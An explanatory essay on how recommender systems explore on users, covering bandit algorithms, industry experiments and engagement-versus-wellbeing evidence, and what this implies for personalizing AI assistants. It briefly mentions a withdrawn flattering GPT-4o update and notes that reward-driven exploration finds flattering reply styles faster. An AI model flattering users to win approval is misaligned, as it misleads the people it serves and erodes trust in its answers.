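# What Recommender Exploration Teaches About Personalizing AI Assistants Safely

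## How recommenders and assistants learn by trying things on users

A recommender system is software that chooses what to show a person, such as the next video, the top news story, or a row of films. An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers requests in conversation. Both work better when they fit the person using them, but neither starts out with all the information needed to do that. Some of it comes from observing what people do with the options the system already offers. To get the rest, the system has to show a user options whose value to them is uncertain and learn from the response, which engineers call exploration. Exploitation, in the technical sense, means choosing only the option that is best according to current data.

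Recommenders have explored on their users at large scale since the late 2000s, and researchers are now carrying the same methods over to assistants.

### Why a system has to try things

A news site shows a visitor one headline and records whether the visitor clicks. It gets no information about the headlines it didn't show. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) calls this bandit feedback. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payoffs and sees the payoff only of the machine he plays. Each option is called an "arm".

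The obvious rule, called greedy, is to always show the option with the best average so far. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, recall the standard example of how it fails. Each option is shown once, and by chance the best option gets no click while a worse one does. The best option now has an average of 0, and the worse one's average will stay above 0 however often it fails later. The rule therefore never shows the best option again, so it never collects the data that could correct the mistake.

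Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy system can get stuck on the wrong option for good whenever a decoy exists. A decoy is a mistaken picture of the options that ranks the wrong one first but gets that option's value right. When the system keeps showing that option, the results match the mistaken picture, so the system never sees evidence against it. The case for deliberate exploration is strong, but it depends on the setting. The chance of getting stuck may be very small, and variety among users can do some of the exploring. If different people have different favourites, a greedy system ends up showing many options anyway, and in some models that is enough. Large experiments have also given mixed results, with greedy rules doing well in some settings.

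The usual yardstick is regret, the reward an algorithm loses by not choosing the best option every time. If μ* is the best option's average reward and μ(aₜ) that of the option chosen in round t, then after T rounds

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

A greedy rule stuck on an inferior option loses the same amount every round, so its regret grows linearly. With a good algorithm, the loss per round shrinks towards zero.

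A contextual bandit is an algorithm that uses what it has on record about a user to pick one option at a time, receives feedback on that option only, and updates. It no longer searches for one best option for everyone, because an option that suits some users may be terrible for others. It is built to increase the reward signal, a measured response chosen by its designers, such as clicks, watch time, or thumbs-up.

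### Three rules and one example

Suppose an assistant can answer in style A or style B. Style A has 60 likes in 100 trials, and style B has 3 in 5. Both average 0.6. A greedy rule compares only the averages, so it has no basis for preferring either style, even though A has been tried twenty times as often.

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest fix. With a small probability ε the algorithm picks at random, and otherwise it picks the option with the best average. *Where to Explore* (Chen and Hegde, 2025), a paper from a large streaming platform, gives 5% as a common setting. With a constant ε, the algorithm never stops exploring. If B's true like rate were 0.2 below A's, an algorithm with ε set to 5% would keep sending B in one message out of forty, losing about 5,000 likes per million messages. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) shows that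 shrinking ε over time solves this problem, but in its simulations the method worked badly when ε shrank at the wrong rate.

Upper confidence bound methods (UCB) explore where the data are thin. The version that Auer and colleagues call UCB1 adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to each option's average, where t is the number of trials so far and n is how many of them went to that option. At t = 105:

| Style | Likes / trials | Average | Bonus | UCB score |
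|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 / 100 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| B | 3 / 5 | 0.60 | 1.36 | 1.96 |

UCB1 tries B. B's score of 1.96 exceeds the maximum like rate of 1 because it includes a bonus for uncertainty, which is large after only five trials. As B collects trials, the bonus shrinks, and UCB1 keeps favoring B only if people like it. For two options whose like rates differ by 0.2, a bound proved by Auer and colleagues limits the expected loss to about 550 likes over a million messages, compared with 5,000 under the constant 5% rule.

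However, UCB1 responds slowly to negative feedback early on. If every further user disliked style B, the algorithm would send it thirteen times in a row before A's score overtook B's.

Thompson sampling makes better use of randomness. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) describes the version for yes-or-no rewards. Each option starts with a Beta(1,1) distribution, which treats every like rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. A like adds one to the first number and a dislike adds one to the second, so A is now at Beta(61,41) and B at Beta(4,3). The algorithm draws one random value from each distribution and shows the style with the higher draw. Draws for A cluster near 0.6 while draws for B vary widely, and B wins about 46% of the time. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example in which the method picks three options with probabilities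 of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It keeps trying the uncertain third option but almost never tries the second, which the data have nearly ruled out.

Companies do not always use the cleverer rules. Chen and Hegde point out that UCB needs reliable uncertainty estimates, which many modern ranking models do not provide, and that Thompson sampling makes the amount of exploration hard to control. Their own platform used a cruder method, placing a row of random titles from a vetted pool far enough down the homepage that users reached it in about one session in ten. Engagement (how much people use the product) rose by 0.28%, just short of statistical significance.

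### Yahoo's front page

Yahoo's front page was an early large case. It highlighted one news story from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treated each story as an arm and each click as a reward of 1. Its algorithm, LinUCB, estimates a visitor's chance of clicking as a weighted sum of the visitor's features, then adds a bonus that is larger when the story has been shown to few similar visitors. The only features were how closely the visitor matched each of five clusters of readers, plus a constant.

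Li and colleagues tested LinUCB by replaying a log of past Yahoo visits instead of serving live readers. In May 2009, Yahoo had set aside a random slice of page views and shown a randomly chosen story on each. Whenever LinUCB picked the story the visitor had seen, the researchers kept the event and let the algorithm learn from it; otherwise they discarded it. Because the original stories were chosen at random, the kept events are a fair sample of what LinUCB would have encountered live, at least if visits are independent of one another.

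On a week of data covering about 36 million events, LinUCB drew 12.5% more clicks than an epsilon-greedy rule that ignored who the visitor was. Most of this gain came from personalization, since epsilon-greedy with the same user features gained 10.8% and UCB without any features gained nothing.

Li and colleagues measured clicks separately for a learning share of traffic, on which the algorithm explored, and a deployment share, which got its best current guess. Under plain epsilon-greedy, visitors in the learning share clicked about 17% less often than those in the deployment share. Under plain UCB, a smarter way to explore, the gap was under 2%.

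A companion paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), checked whether replay predicts live results. Three epsilon-greedy models ran on real traffic, each with at least two million views a day, and the replayed figures closely tracked the live ones. LinUCB was not one of the three, so the 12.5% is still an estimate, though a well-grounded one. Producing that estimate also required exploration on real people, who were shown a randomly chosen story in some 40 million page views.

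### Learning about a crowd and learning about a person

Yahoo's system learned about kinds of readers. In *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System*, Guo, Naeff and colleagues (2023) applied the method to individual users of Meta's short-video feed, with a separate UCB bonus for every pair of user and topic. In their example, a user has clicked on 99 of 100 football videos and 1 of 3 romantic ones. Three trials are weak evidence that the user dislikes romantic videos, so the bonus gives the topic another chance.

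To find out whether this helped, they ran an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares the results. While the bandit learned about each person, the A/B test measured whether the average user played more videos with the bandit switched on. The increase was about 0.5%. At first both groups shared one ranking model, which Meta retrained daily on everyone's data, so the control group benefited from trials run only on the test group. Guo and colleagues had to train separate models to get a fair comparison. The leak matters for users as well as for the statistics, because it means that a trial on one person changes what other people see.

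The control group also showed a feedback loop, in which a system's choices shape the data it uses to learn its next choices. The system had better information about which topics had potential for its most active users, but it still failed to explore them.

It matters whether a system learns about each user or only about users on average. Style A's 60 likes in 100 may come from people who each like the style about 60% of the time, or from 60 people who always like it and 40 who never do. An A/B test that reports averages gives the same result in both cases, so it can find the more popular style but can't identify the 40 people who never like Style A.

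### Where assistants do something similar

A company that tests two versions of a model on live traffic is exploring on a population. This is the bandit method Slivkins calls explore-first, which tries each option a fixed number of times and then gives everyone the one that performed best. The method is simple, but users randomly assigned to the worse version stay with it until the test ends, however clear the early results are.

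Chat products also gather feedback one reply at a time. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is bandit feedback, meaning it rates only the reply the user saw, not others the model might have given. When the product shows two answers and asks which is better, it gets a direct comparison on the same request. Stored memory keeps what a user has already revealed, and it becomes part of exploration only if the system varies how it uses the memory and tracks the user's reaction.

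None of these features proves that a product explores on individual users. A company may use a rating to train the next model for everyone, to compare two versions, or to build a profile of one user, and the button looks the same in each case. To find out which, outsiders need the company's own account of its pipeline, like the one OpenAI gave after it withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025.

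Per-user exploration exists in research. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents FABLE, a small layer that sits outside an unmodified language model and runs Thompson sampling separately for each user. For each request, FABLE chooses whether to consult memory, whether to look something up or ask the user a question, and how to phrase the reply. It receives the user's reaction as a single number for the whole combination of choices. It then spreads that number across the individual choices, so that a dislike of clarifying questions, for example, carries over to other combinations that include one.

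Two design choices in FABLE limit exploration. A filter removes forbidden actions, such as skipping a mandatory confirmation, before sampling. The layer learns only how a user departs from a fixed default score, so it does not have to learn sensible behaviour from scratch. FABLE also keeps each user's data separate, unlike Meta's shared model.

On a benchmark covering four domains, FABLE raised a personalized reward score by 0.077 over the plain model and improved the match to preferred reply length by 0.281. Task success did not clearly change. Because the length preferences were synthetic, the result is evidence that the method can recover preferences set by experimenters, but it does not establish whether real users would be better off.

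### Three sources of harm

Harm can enter this process through a bad trial, through the use made of what trials taught, or through a poor goal.

A bad trial hurts the person the system tries it on, such as whoever receives the thirteen unwelcome replies in the example above. Slivkins and colleagues note that exploration can be wasteful and risky for the current user, and arguably unfair, because the benefits go mainly to later users. This concern dates back to the original application of bandits, which according to Slivkins was the design of medical trials that would yield useful data while harming patients as little as possible. A bad trial on a news page shows someone a dull headline, but an assistant that tests a brisker tone on someone in crisis may do real damage.

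A system can also learn something it should not act on from trials that are each harmless. For example, a feed might learn, from videos nobody minded seeing, that one user cannot stop watching gambling clips after midnight. Showing that user more of these clips is exploitation in the technical sense, and it also takes advantage of the user's weakness. Switching off exploration at that point would not prevent this, because the system already has the data.

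A goal is poor when the reward signal doesn't track what is good for the user. Every algorithm described here takes its reward as given, whether that is likes, clicks or plays. If people like flattery, an algorithm that explores better will find the flattering style sooner.

Regret measures only the reward lost on a bad trial, so an unwelcome reply counts as one lost like whether it bored the user or frightened them. The midnight gambling clips and the flattering reply both count as successes.

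## The case that limited exploration is good for users

Engineers who build recommenders tend to see exploration as a way to benefit users. They argue that without it, a system keeps recommending what it already knows a person likes, and the range of its recommendations narrows. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, add that people enjoy the same kind of content less as they get more of it. If exploration is limited, the engineers expect it to produce few unwanted recommendations and enough later benefit to outweigh them.

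Exploration helps users partly by finding good new videos. A new video has no views, so the system knows little about it until it shows the video to someone. If the first viewers like it, the system can recommend it widely. Exploration also helps the system discover a user's other interests, such as a football fan's liking for cooking videos. The engineers' evidence for both benefits comes from company experiments, while outside audits have looked at whether real feeds narrow as the engineers fear.

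### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

Suppose a platform shows untested videos to only half of its users. When one of those videos turns out to be good, the recommender starts offering it to everyone, including the users who did none of the exploring. Because only one group sees the bad videos but both get the good ones, an A/B test can make exploration look useless or harmful even when it has improved the service for everyone. This resembles the leak between the groups in Meta's test, except that it happens through the shared catalogue rather than the shared ranking model. *PinEqualizer* (2026), a paper on Pinterest's exploration system, describes the same problem.

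To measure what exploration finds, Google's engineers randomly split users into two groups and videos into two pools. Each group sees videos only from its own pool, and exploration runs for only one group. Good videos discovered through exploration stay in that group's pool, so the engineers can see the effect by comparing the two pools.

The short-video app Kwai, where creators upload over 4 million videos a day, uses a similar layout. According to *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025), Kwai's system sends each new video to 200 selected users, and the engineers then count the videos that reach a much larger audience. A video can reach that many people only if the ordinary recommender also recommends it, so the count excludes videos whose views came only from exploration.

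Google's test used a similar idea, counting a video as discoverable if it attracted an audience after its trial. With exploration switched on, the number of discoverable videos grew by about 50% over three months.

The split also limits people in a small test cell to a small slice of the catalogue, so the system has fewer good matches for them. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) compares a cell holding 2% of viewers and 2% of creators with one holding 10% of each. Viewers in the smaller cell spent about 20% less time on exploration content. Comparing two cells of equal size is still fair because both have this limitation, but an effect measured inside a small cell may not match the effect on the whole platform.

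Pinterest chose a method that needs fewer resources. It runs an ordinary A/B test and counts the positive responses to rarely shown content in each group. Some of the benefit still reaches the control group, so this method probably understates the gain.

### Does a larger catalogue help anyone?

A 50 per cent increase in discoverable videos benefits the people who made them. To test whether viewers also benefit, Google's engineers removed part of the catalogue for some users for four weeks, and those users' satisfaction fell. The reasoning is that if a smaller catalogue makes the service worse, a larger one should make it better.

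That last step is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A cut can remove videos that people already love, whereas exploration adds videos that few people have found yet, and the hundredth good cooking video is probably worth less to a viewer than the first. Still, the removal test is the closest thing to direct evidence linking catalogue exploration to what users experience.

Four weeks may also be too short to see the full effect. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry experience, reports that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily use takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. Sometimes the effect also reverses. When Facebook began to send only relevant notifications, time spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse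 in a test, users at first worked harder to refine their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Neither company was testing exploration, but both cases show that an early rise or fall in engagement is weak evidence for or against a change.

A platform can also enlarge its catalogue with fewer trials. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, added a filter to YouTube's exploration system for short videos. For each new video the system keeps a Beta distribution of its satisfaction rate, the same bookkeeping that Thompson sampling uses. If μ is the mean of that distribution and σ its standard deviation, the filter withholds the video from any user whose predicted chance of being satisfied is below

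μ − 2σ.

The filter becomes strict only once there is evidence about who a video is for, as the counts from the earlier example of styles A and B show. A video with 60 satisfied viewers out of 100 has a μ of about 0.60 and a σ of about 0.05, so the filter blocks users whose predicted chance is below 0.50. A video with 3 satisfied viewers out of 5 has a σ of about 0.17, which puts the cutoff near 0.22, so most people can still receive it.

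In a live test that again split both users and videos, trial showings fell by 20% while the recommendable catalogue grew by 10%. Two satisfaction measures rose by 50% and 40%. Some of that rise is almost automatic, since the filter removes the showings with the worst predictions. The catalogue's growth is more impressive because it was achieved while showing fewer people a bad match.

### Finding new interests for one person

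Chen and colleagues tested whether exploration helps the users who experience it. Their recommender, on a platform with billions of users, chose candidates from 10 million items. It already included some random sampling, so the study compares more exploration with less and has no group without exploration.

One version simply spread its choices more widely. During training, the engineers added a bonus, with a weight called α, for assigning similar probabilities to many items instead of concentrating on a few. Another version changed the reward. If a recommendation earned a reward R, the system trained on

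- c·R if the item revealed a new interest,
- R otherwise,

with c set to 4 in the live test. An item revealed a new interest if the user enjoyed it and it belonged to a topic the user had not engaged with in the past seven days. Because c multiplies the reward, a surprise that the user ignored earned 4 × 0 = 0. The system got extra credit only for surprises that people liked.

Before the versions went live, Chen and colleagues compared them on held-out records of what users had done. Accuracy here measures how well a list picks out items the user went on to choose. Diversity is the share of pairs of items in a list that come from different topics. A welcome surprise is an item the user enjoyed from a topic new to them.

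| Version | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Welcome surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recommender | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| Wider spread (α = 0.5) | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
| Extra reward for new interests | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |

Both changes made the lists more diverse by almost the same amount. In the live tests, the wider spread did not significantly raise the platform's measure of enjoyment, and at α = 0.5 the results were slightly worse. The extra reward significantly raised enjoyment over six weeks. Users in that group engaged with more topics than the control group, and the gap widened from week to week. When the engineers rewarded unfamiliar creators instead of unfamiliar topics, enjoyment did not change.

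Variety by itself had no measurable benefit for users. The version that worked learned which surprises people welcome. These results weaken the case for exploration in general, but they are good evidence for the narrower claim that a recommender can lead people to new interests and leave them enjoying the platform more.

Google's engineers also ran a neural linear bandit on the short-video platform for six weeks. It uses a deep network to describe users and videos, then fits a simple linear model on top, whose uncertainty is easy to calculate. Many ranking models lack such an uncertainty estimate, as Chen and Hegde pointed out. Users who had the bandit engaged with 1.25% more topics.

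The bandit only partly avoids the feedback loop. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that it learns from the moves between interests that users have already made on the platform. If hardly anyone has gone from football to pottery, perhaps because the system never suggested it, the bandit has little data to support suggesting it now.

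A language model can propose such a move from general knowledge. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of over 30 days on a platform with billions of users. A small Gemini model read each user's watch history, summarised the user's interests and suggested related new ones. Watch time and the number of topics that users engaged with each rose by 0.04%, and the number of users with several lasting topics rose by 0.03%. These gains are statistically significant but tiny, and they can't all be attributed to exploration, because the system also used the summaries of existing interests to find videos.

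Videos from the suggested new interests were shown 41% less often than videos from the known ones, because the downstream ranking model rarely selected them. Once shown, they were 13.6% more likely to be watched. The ranker probably selected only the strongest new-interest videos, so the higher watch rate doesn't prove that people want more novelty than the system estimates. If the ranker selected more of them, the advantage might shrink or disappear.

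### How much exploration people put up with

Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, directly measured how exploration affects users' satisfaction in the short term. They asked more than 600 people to pick a film from a made-up streaming service that displayed five recommendations at a time. Depending on the group, zero to five of those recommendations were chosen at random. Random selection was a deliberate worst case, since a real system would choose its exploratory recommendations more carefully.

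When one or two of the recommended films were random, people did not rate the recommendations as significantly less relevant, helpful or transparent. With more random films, the ratings dropped sharply. Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, a post about the study, adds that people also interacted much less with the recommendations when many were random. Heavy exploration can therefore defeat its own purpose, because a system learns little from people who rarely respond.

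The evidence that one or two random films do no harm is limited. The study had about a hundred people in each of its six conditions, enough to detect a large drop in satisfaction but far too few to detect the changes of a fraction of a per cent on which companies base decisions. It also covered only one choice, made by people with nothing at stake. Someone who gets two bad suggestions in every five, every evening, may feel differently after a month.

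The streaming platform in Chen and Hegde's study had enough users to look for smaller effects. One group of users saw a row of random titles, called "Something Completely Different", low on the homepage. For another group, the engineers inserted random titles from the same pool into the "Recommended for You" row near the top. They tried to keep the amount of exploration equal by giving each version positions that accounted for about 1% of homepage engagement. For example, if the "Recommended for You" row received 20% of engagement, random titles would fill 5% of its positions.

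The separate row produced a gain of 0.28% (p = 0.062), while the mixed row produced a fall of 0.13% (p = 0.431). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect. Neither result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, so the experiment does not establish that the separate row helps or that mixing hurts.

Chen and Hegde do not report a direct comparison of the two placements. Assuming three groups of similar size, a rough calculation from the p-values suggests that the gap of 0.41 points is about two and a half standard errors, so the evidence for a difference between the placements may be stronger than the evidence for either result alone. A likely reason for the difference is that people who have scrolled that far have already passed over the system's best guesses and are more open to something else.

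The platform then used the random data to make recommendations. If people who had watched film A also tended to watch film B when it appeared in the random row, the system began suggesting B to other viewers of A. Adding these suggestions to the homepage raised engagement by 0.94% (p < 0.001). This is the trade-off the engineers describe, in which exploration does too little harm to detect and later brings a clear gain. However, the control group got no extra source of suggestions, so some of the gain may come from having another source, regardless of the data behind it.

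The vetted pool and the capped placement limited the risk, and both safeguards might also suit assistants. Another approach is to explore only among items the system already rates highly. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes how Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, tested this in its product feed. On any visit, the recommender gives high scores to many more products than it can show. Taobao collected the unshown products over 30 days and gave them another chance to appear. Discovery rose significantly and engagement rose slightly. When the engineers instead promoted products whose appeal the model could not predict confidently, engagement fell and discovery did not increase.

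*From Waste to Discovery* concludes that exploration need not reduce engagement. That may be true of exploration as Taobao practises it, but a high score means the model already predicts that the user will like the product. Trying such a product is less risky and provides less information about the products whose appeal the model predicts least accurately.

### When more exploration stops helping

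Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, challenge the idea that everyone can take the same dose. They call a user saturated once additional exploration no longer makes the recommendations more useful. If U is usefulness and E the amount of exploration, saturation begins where

∂E[U | E] / ∂E ≤ 0,

the E[ ] on top being an average. A plateau counts as well as a decline.

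Ayiku and colleagues looked for this point in two public datasets, one with about a million film ratings by 6,040 people and one with 19 million music plays by 1,000 people. They used four standard recommenders to produce lists for these users, sorted the lists by how widely the items spread across categories, and checked how often the lists contained the item the user chose next. On the music data, one common method got steadily worse as its lists became more varied, while a neural method improved at first and then levelled off. On the film data, accuracy mostly stayed flat. Users with short histories reached saturation earliest.

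The worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. No experiment varied how much exploration the people in these datasets received. The lists varied because the models and users did, and an erratic user may get both a scattered list and a poor prediction. The measure of usefulness is also biased against novelty. It counts only correct predictions of what people chose without seeing these recommendations, so a wonderful film they had never heard of counts as a miss.

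The result for users with short histories may be partly an artefact. There may be no correct predictions for a user with few recorded choices in two neighbouring bands of exploration. The difference between the bands is then zero, which counts as saturation.

If anything, the live tests suggest the opposite. In Chen and colleagues' study, marking welcome surprises in each user's history significantly increased the number of casual users who became core users. Casual users also accounted for most of the extra satisfied watch time in the language-model test. However, that test excluded people without enough watch history, and its engineers credit the gain among casual users mainly to better guesses about their existing interests. To answer Ayiku and colleagues' question, a live experiment would have to vary how much exploration newcomers received, and none of these studies did that.

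### What the measures leave out

The engineers have a decent case that well-aimed exploration produces a larger catalogue and more varied viewing, with a small short-term loss. It is harder to show that users are better off. The satisfaction figures come largely from models that predict whether a person will be satisfied with a video, which is a narrower question than whether the person is glad to have spent the evening watching. Watch time is an even weaker measure of wellbeing. Chen and colleagues define a casual user as someone active on one to four days out of fourteen, and they treat a move to the highly active group as a sign of a better long-term experience. But a person might make that move because they found a new hobby or because they started losing sleep over the app.

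The safeguards have the same limitation. Chen and Hegde's platform removes or relocates the random row if engagement drops significantly. Engagement is thus a guardrail metric, a measure that must not worsen for an experiment to continue. This protects users from boring recommendations, but it would not stop a trial that harmed people while keeping them watching.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports how widely engagement and a user's interests can diverge. A short-video platform ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Judged by use alone, the campaign was a success, because late-night engagement rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. Luo and colleagues attribute them to forced exploration. The campaign showed users content the recommender would not otherwise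 have tried, their response revealed a strong demand for it, and the recommender adjusted what it showed.

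## The case that the harm comes from the goal, not the exploration

The sleep reminders backfired in two steps. The campaign revealed a demand for late-night videos, and the recommender then supplied them, presumably because its reward signal counted viewing at 1 a.m. like any other viewing. People who blame the goal for the harm point to the second step. If the reward signal had penalized lost sleep, the recommender would have used the same discovery to learn which videos to stop showing at night.

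On this view, exploration is only a way of searching. Thompson sampling would find restful bedtime videos as readily as gripping ones if the reward signal favoured them. If a company explored less but kept rewarding watch time, its recommendations would still drift towards gripping videos, only more slowly, so the remedy is a better reward signal.

### An impulsive self and a reflective one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only what they do. They compare it to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

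In their model, each user has two selves. The reflective self judges what the content is worth and decides whether to open the app. The impulsive self reacts to each item, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
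- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then prolongs the session by p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two phases gives

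expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self never opens the app. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the formulas give these results:

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

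A platform that tries different levels of moreishness and keeps the one with the longest sessions will settle on 0.8, where the visit is worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when moreishness is the only thing the platform can vary. More efficient exploration gets the platform there sooner. The platform can't detect the harm from session length alone, because sessions also grow when people stay genuinely interested for longer.

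Maximizing engagement still gives users nearly the best result available if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. When the most engaging content differs from what is best for users, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that was sufficient. Users may still be best off with some moreishness if the more moreish videos are also more valuable.

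All this shows that a well-meaning company could harm its users by trusting engagement, but not that any company has. The model also rests on the optimistic assumption that the reflective self correctly predicts how a typical visit will go, so nobody keeps opening an app that leaves them worse off on average.

### What Twitter users wanted and what they got

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet,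 in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

The algorithm's choices expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread), and more hostility between political camps, by 0.24. Participants also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's choices, by 0.17. They wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18, but across all tweets they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06.

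That last figure limits what the audit can support. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, and users in the audit liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than an unranked feed. The clear mismatch between engagement and what users said they wanted was in politics.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a different goal by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that person most wanted to see. Since the pool of tweets stayed the same, this comes close to isolating the effect of the goal. The new selection was less angry than the algorithm's and made readers happier. It was also less hostile, but mainly because it included fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. It also contained fewer tweets from political opponents.

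People may not always choose that way. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults who arranged their own news feeds kept a similar level of exposure to opposing political views. Their feeds resembled the engagement-maximizing feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Milli and colleagues had warned that their small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm chose, might have contained few civil ones from the other side. Neither study varied the amount of exploration, so both are evidence only about the goal.

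### Engagement as a sign of compulsion

If long use can mean either enjoyment or compulsion, a platform needs a way to tell them apart. Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, looked for one in TikTok data. They asked 1,590 users six questions adapted from a scale for Facebook addiction, covering symptoms such as withdrawal and conflict with the rest of life. They classed people as "highly likely addicted" if they scored at or above the midpoint of a five-point scale on at least four questions, or if they agreed that they were addicted. Of the users surveyed, 436 (27%) fell into this group. Among users aged 18 to 24, the share was 39%.

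These percentages are not reliable estimates for TikTok as a whole, because the participants came from an online panel and the questionnaire is a screening tool with a fairly low threshold, not a diagnosis. The more useful evidence comes from the 107 participants who donated their viewing histories, which covered 4.2 million video views in total.

| Average | Highly likely addicted | Less likely addicted |
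|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | 1 h 27 min | 50 min |
| Time between sessions | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Session length | 8.6 min | 8.1 min |
| Videos watched to the end | 29% | 29% |
| Videos liked, shared or saved | 8% | 9% |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. The groups reacted similarly to individual videos, so a reward signal built from likes and completed views would not show that one group was struggling. Total viewing time is only a weak indicator. When Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on viewing time and three other measures of use, it identified 46% of the highly likely addicted group, and a third of the people it flagged were not in that group. TikTok has far richer data and might do better.

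The results also fit the two-selves model poorly in one respect. In the model, compulsion makes sessions longer, but the reflective self decides whether to open the app. In the study, people who reported compulsion opened the app more often, and their sessions were about as long as everyone else's. With only 107 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in session length. Still, the results suggest that for some users the impulsive self also decides when to open the app.

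### Changing the signal

Google already counts "satisfied daily active users" when it judges exploration, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute says that using surveys to guide recommendations is "far from pervasive". Kleinberg and colleagues propose using surveys mainly to find out when engagement can be trusted. A platform could ask people how they felt after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. The platform could also insert a suggested break and see how many people leave immediately, since people who are still interested tend to continue. Inserting breaks is also an experiment on users, but it helps the company find out whether its goal is right.

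Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind the Kwai app, has gone further and trained its ranking model on survey answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tap question below the video, "Are you satisfied with this video?" Because answers are rare, the engineers gave them their own part of the model so that the far more numerous clicks and watch times would not outweigh them. They tested the system for seven days in two parts of a short-video platform, on 5.1% of the main traffic. Satisfied answers rose by 0.93% in one part and 0.53% in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a per cent in each.

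The engineers see these results as evidence that satisfaction and engagement can improve together. That may be right, but the survey may share the weaknesses of engagement data. Like the satisfaction measures used to judge exploration, it covers single videos rather than the whole evening. The engineers considered the survey valid because people who answered "satisfied" also watched and interacted more than usual, but agreement with engagement data is weak support for a survey meant to correct those data.

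Later in 2026, much the same group of Kuaishou engineers tried to get more out of the behavioural data alone. In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, Shao, He and colleagues (2026) observe that clicks, watch time and likes often rank the same videos differently. Their model estimates a score for each video and the uncertainty of that score, and learns most from the videos on which the signals conflict. They report that its rankings agree better with users' questionnaire answers. But the method can only rebalance signals the platform already has. If compulsive viewing looks like ordinary viewing in all of them, as the TikTok data suggest it might, reweighting them will not reveal it.

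Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained on survey answers about people's true interests raised engagement, retention and satisfaction on Facebook's short videos. In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, looked for a signal of delayed value by asking people whether they intended to return to the platform for similar content. The published version reports a 14-day A/B test that measured short-term retention.

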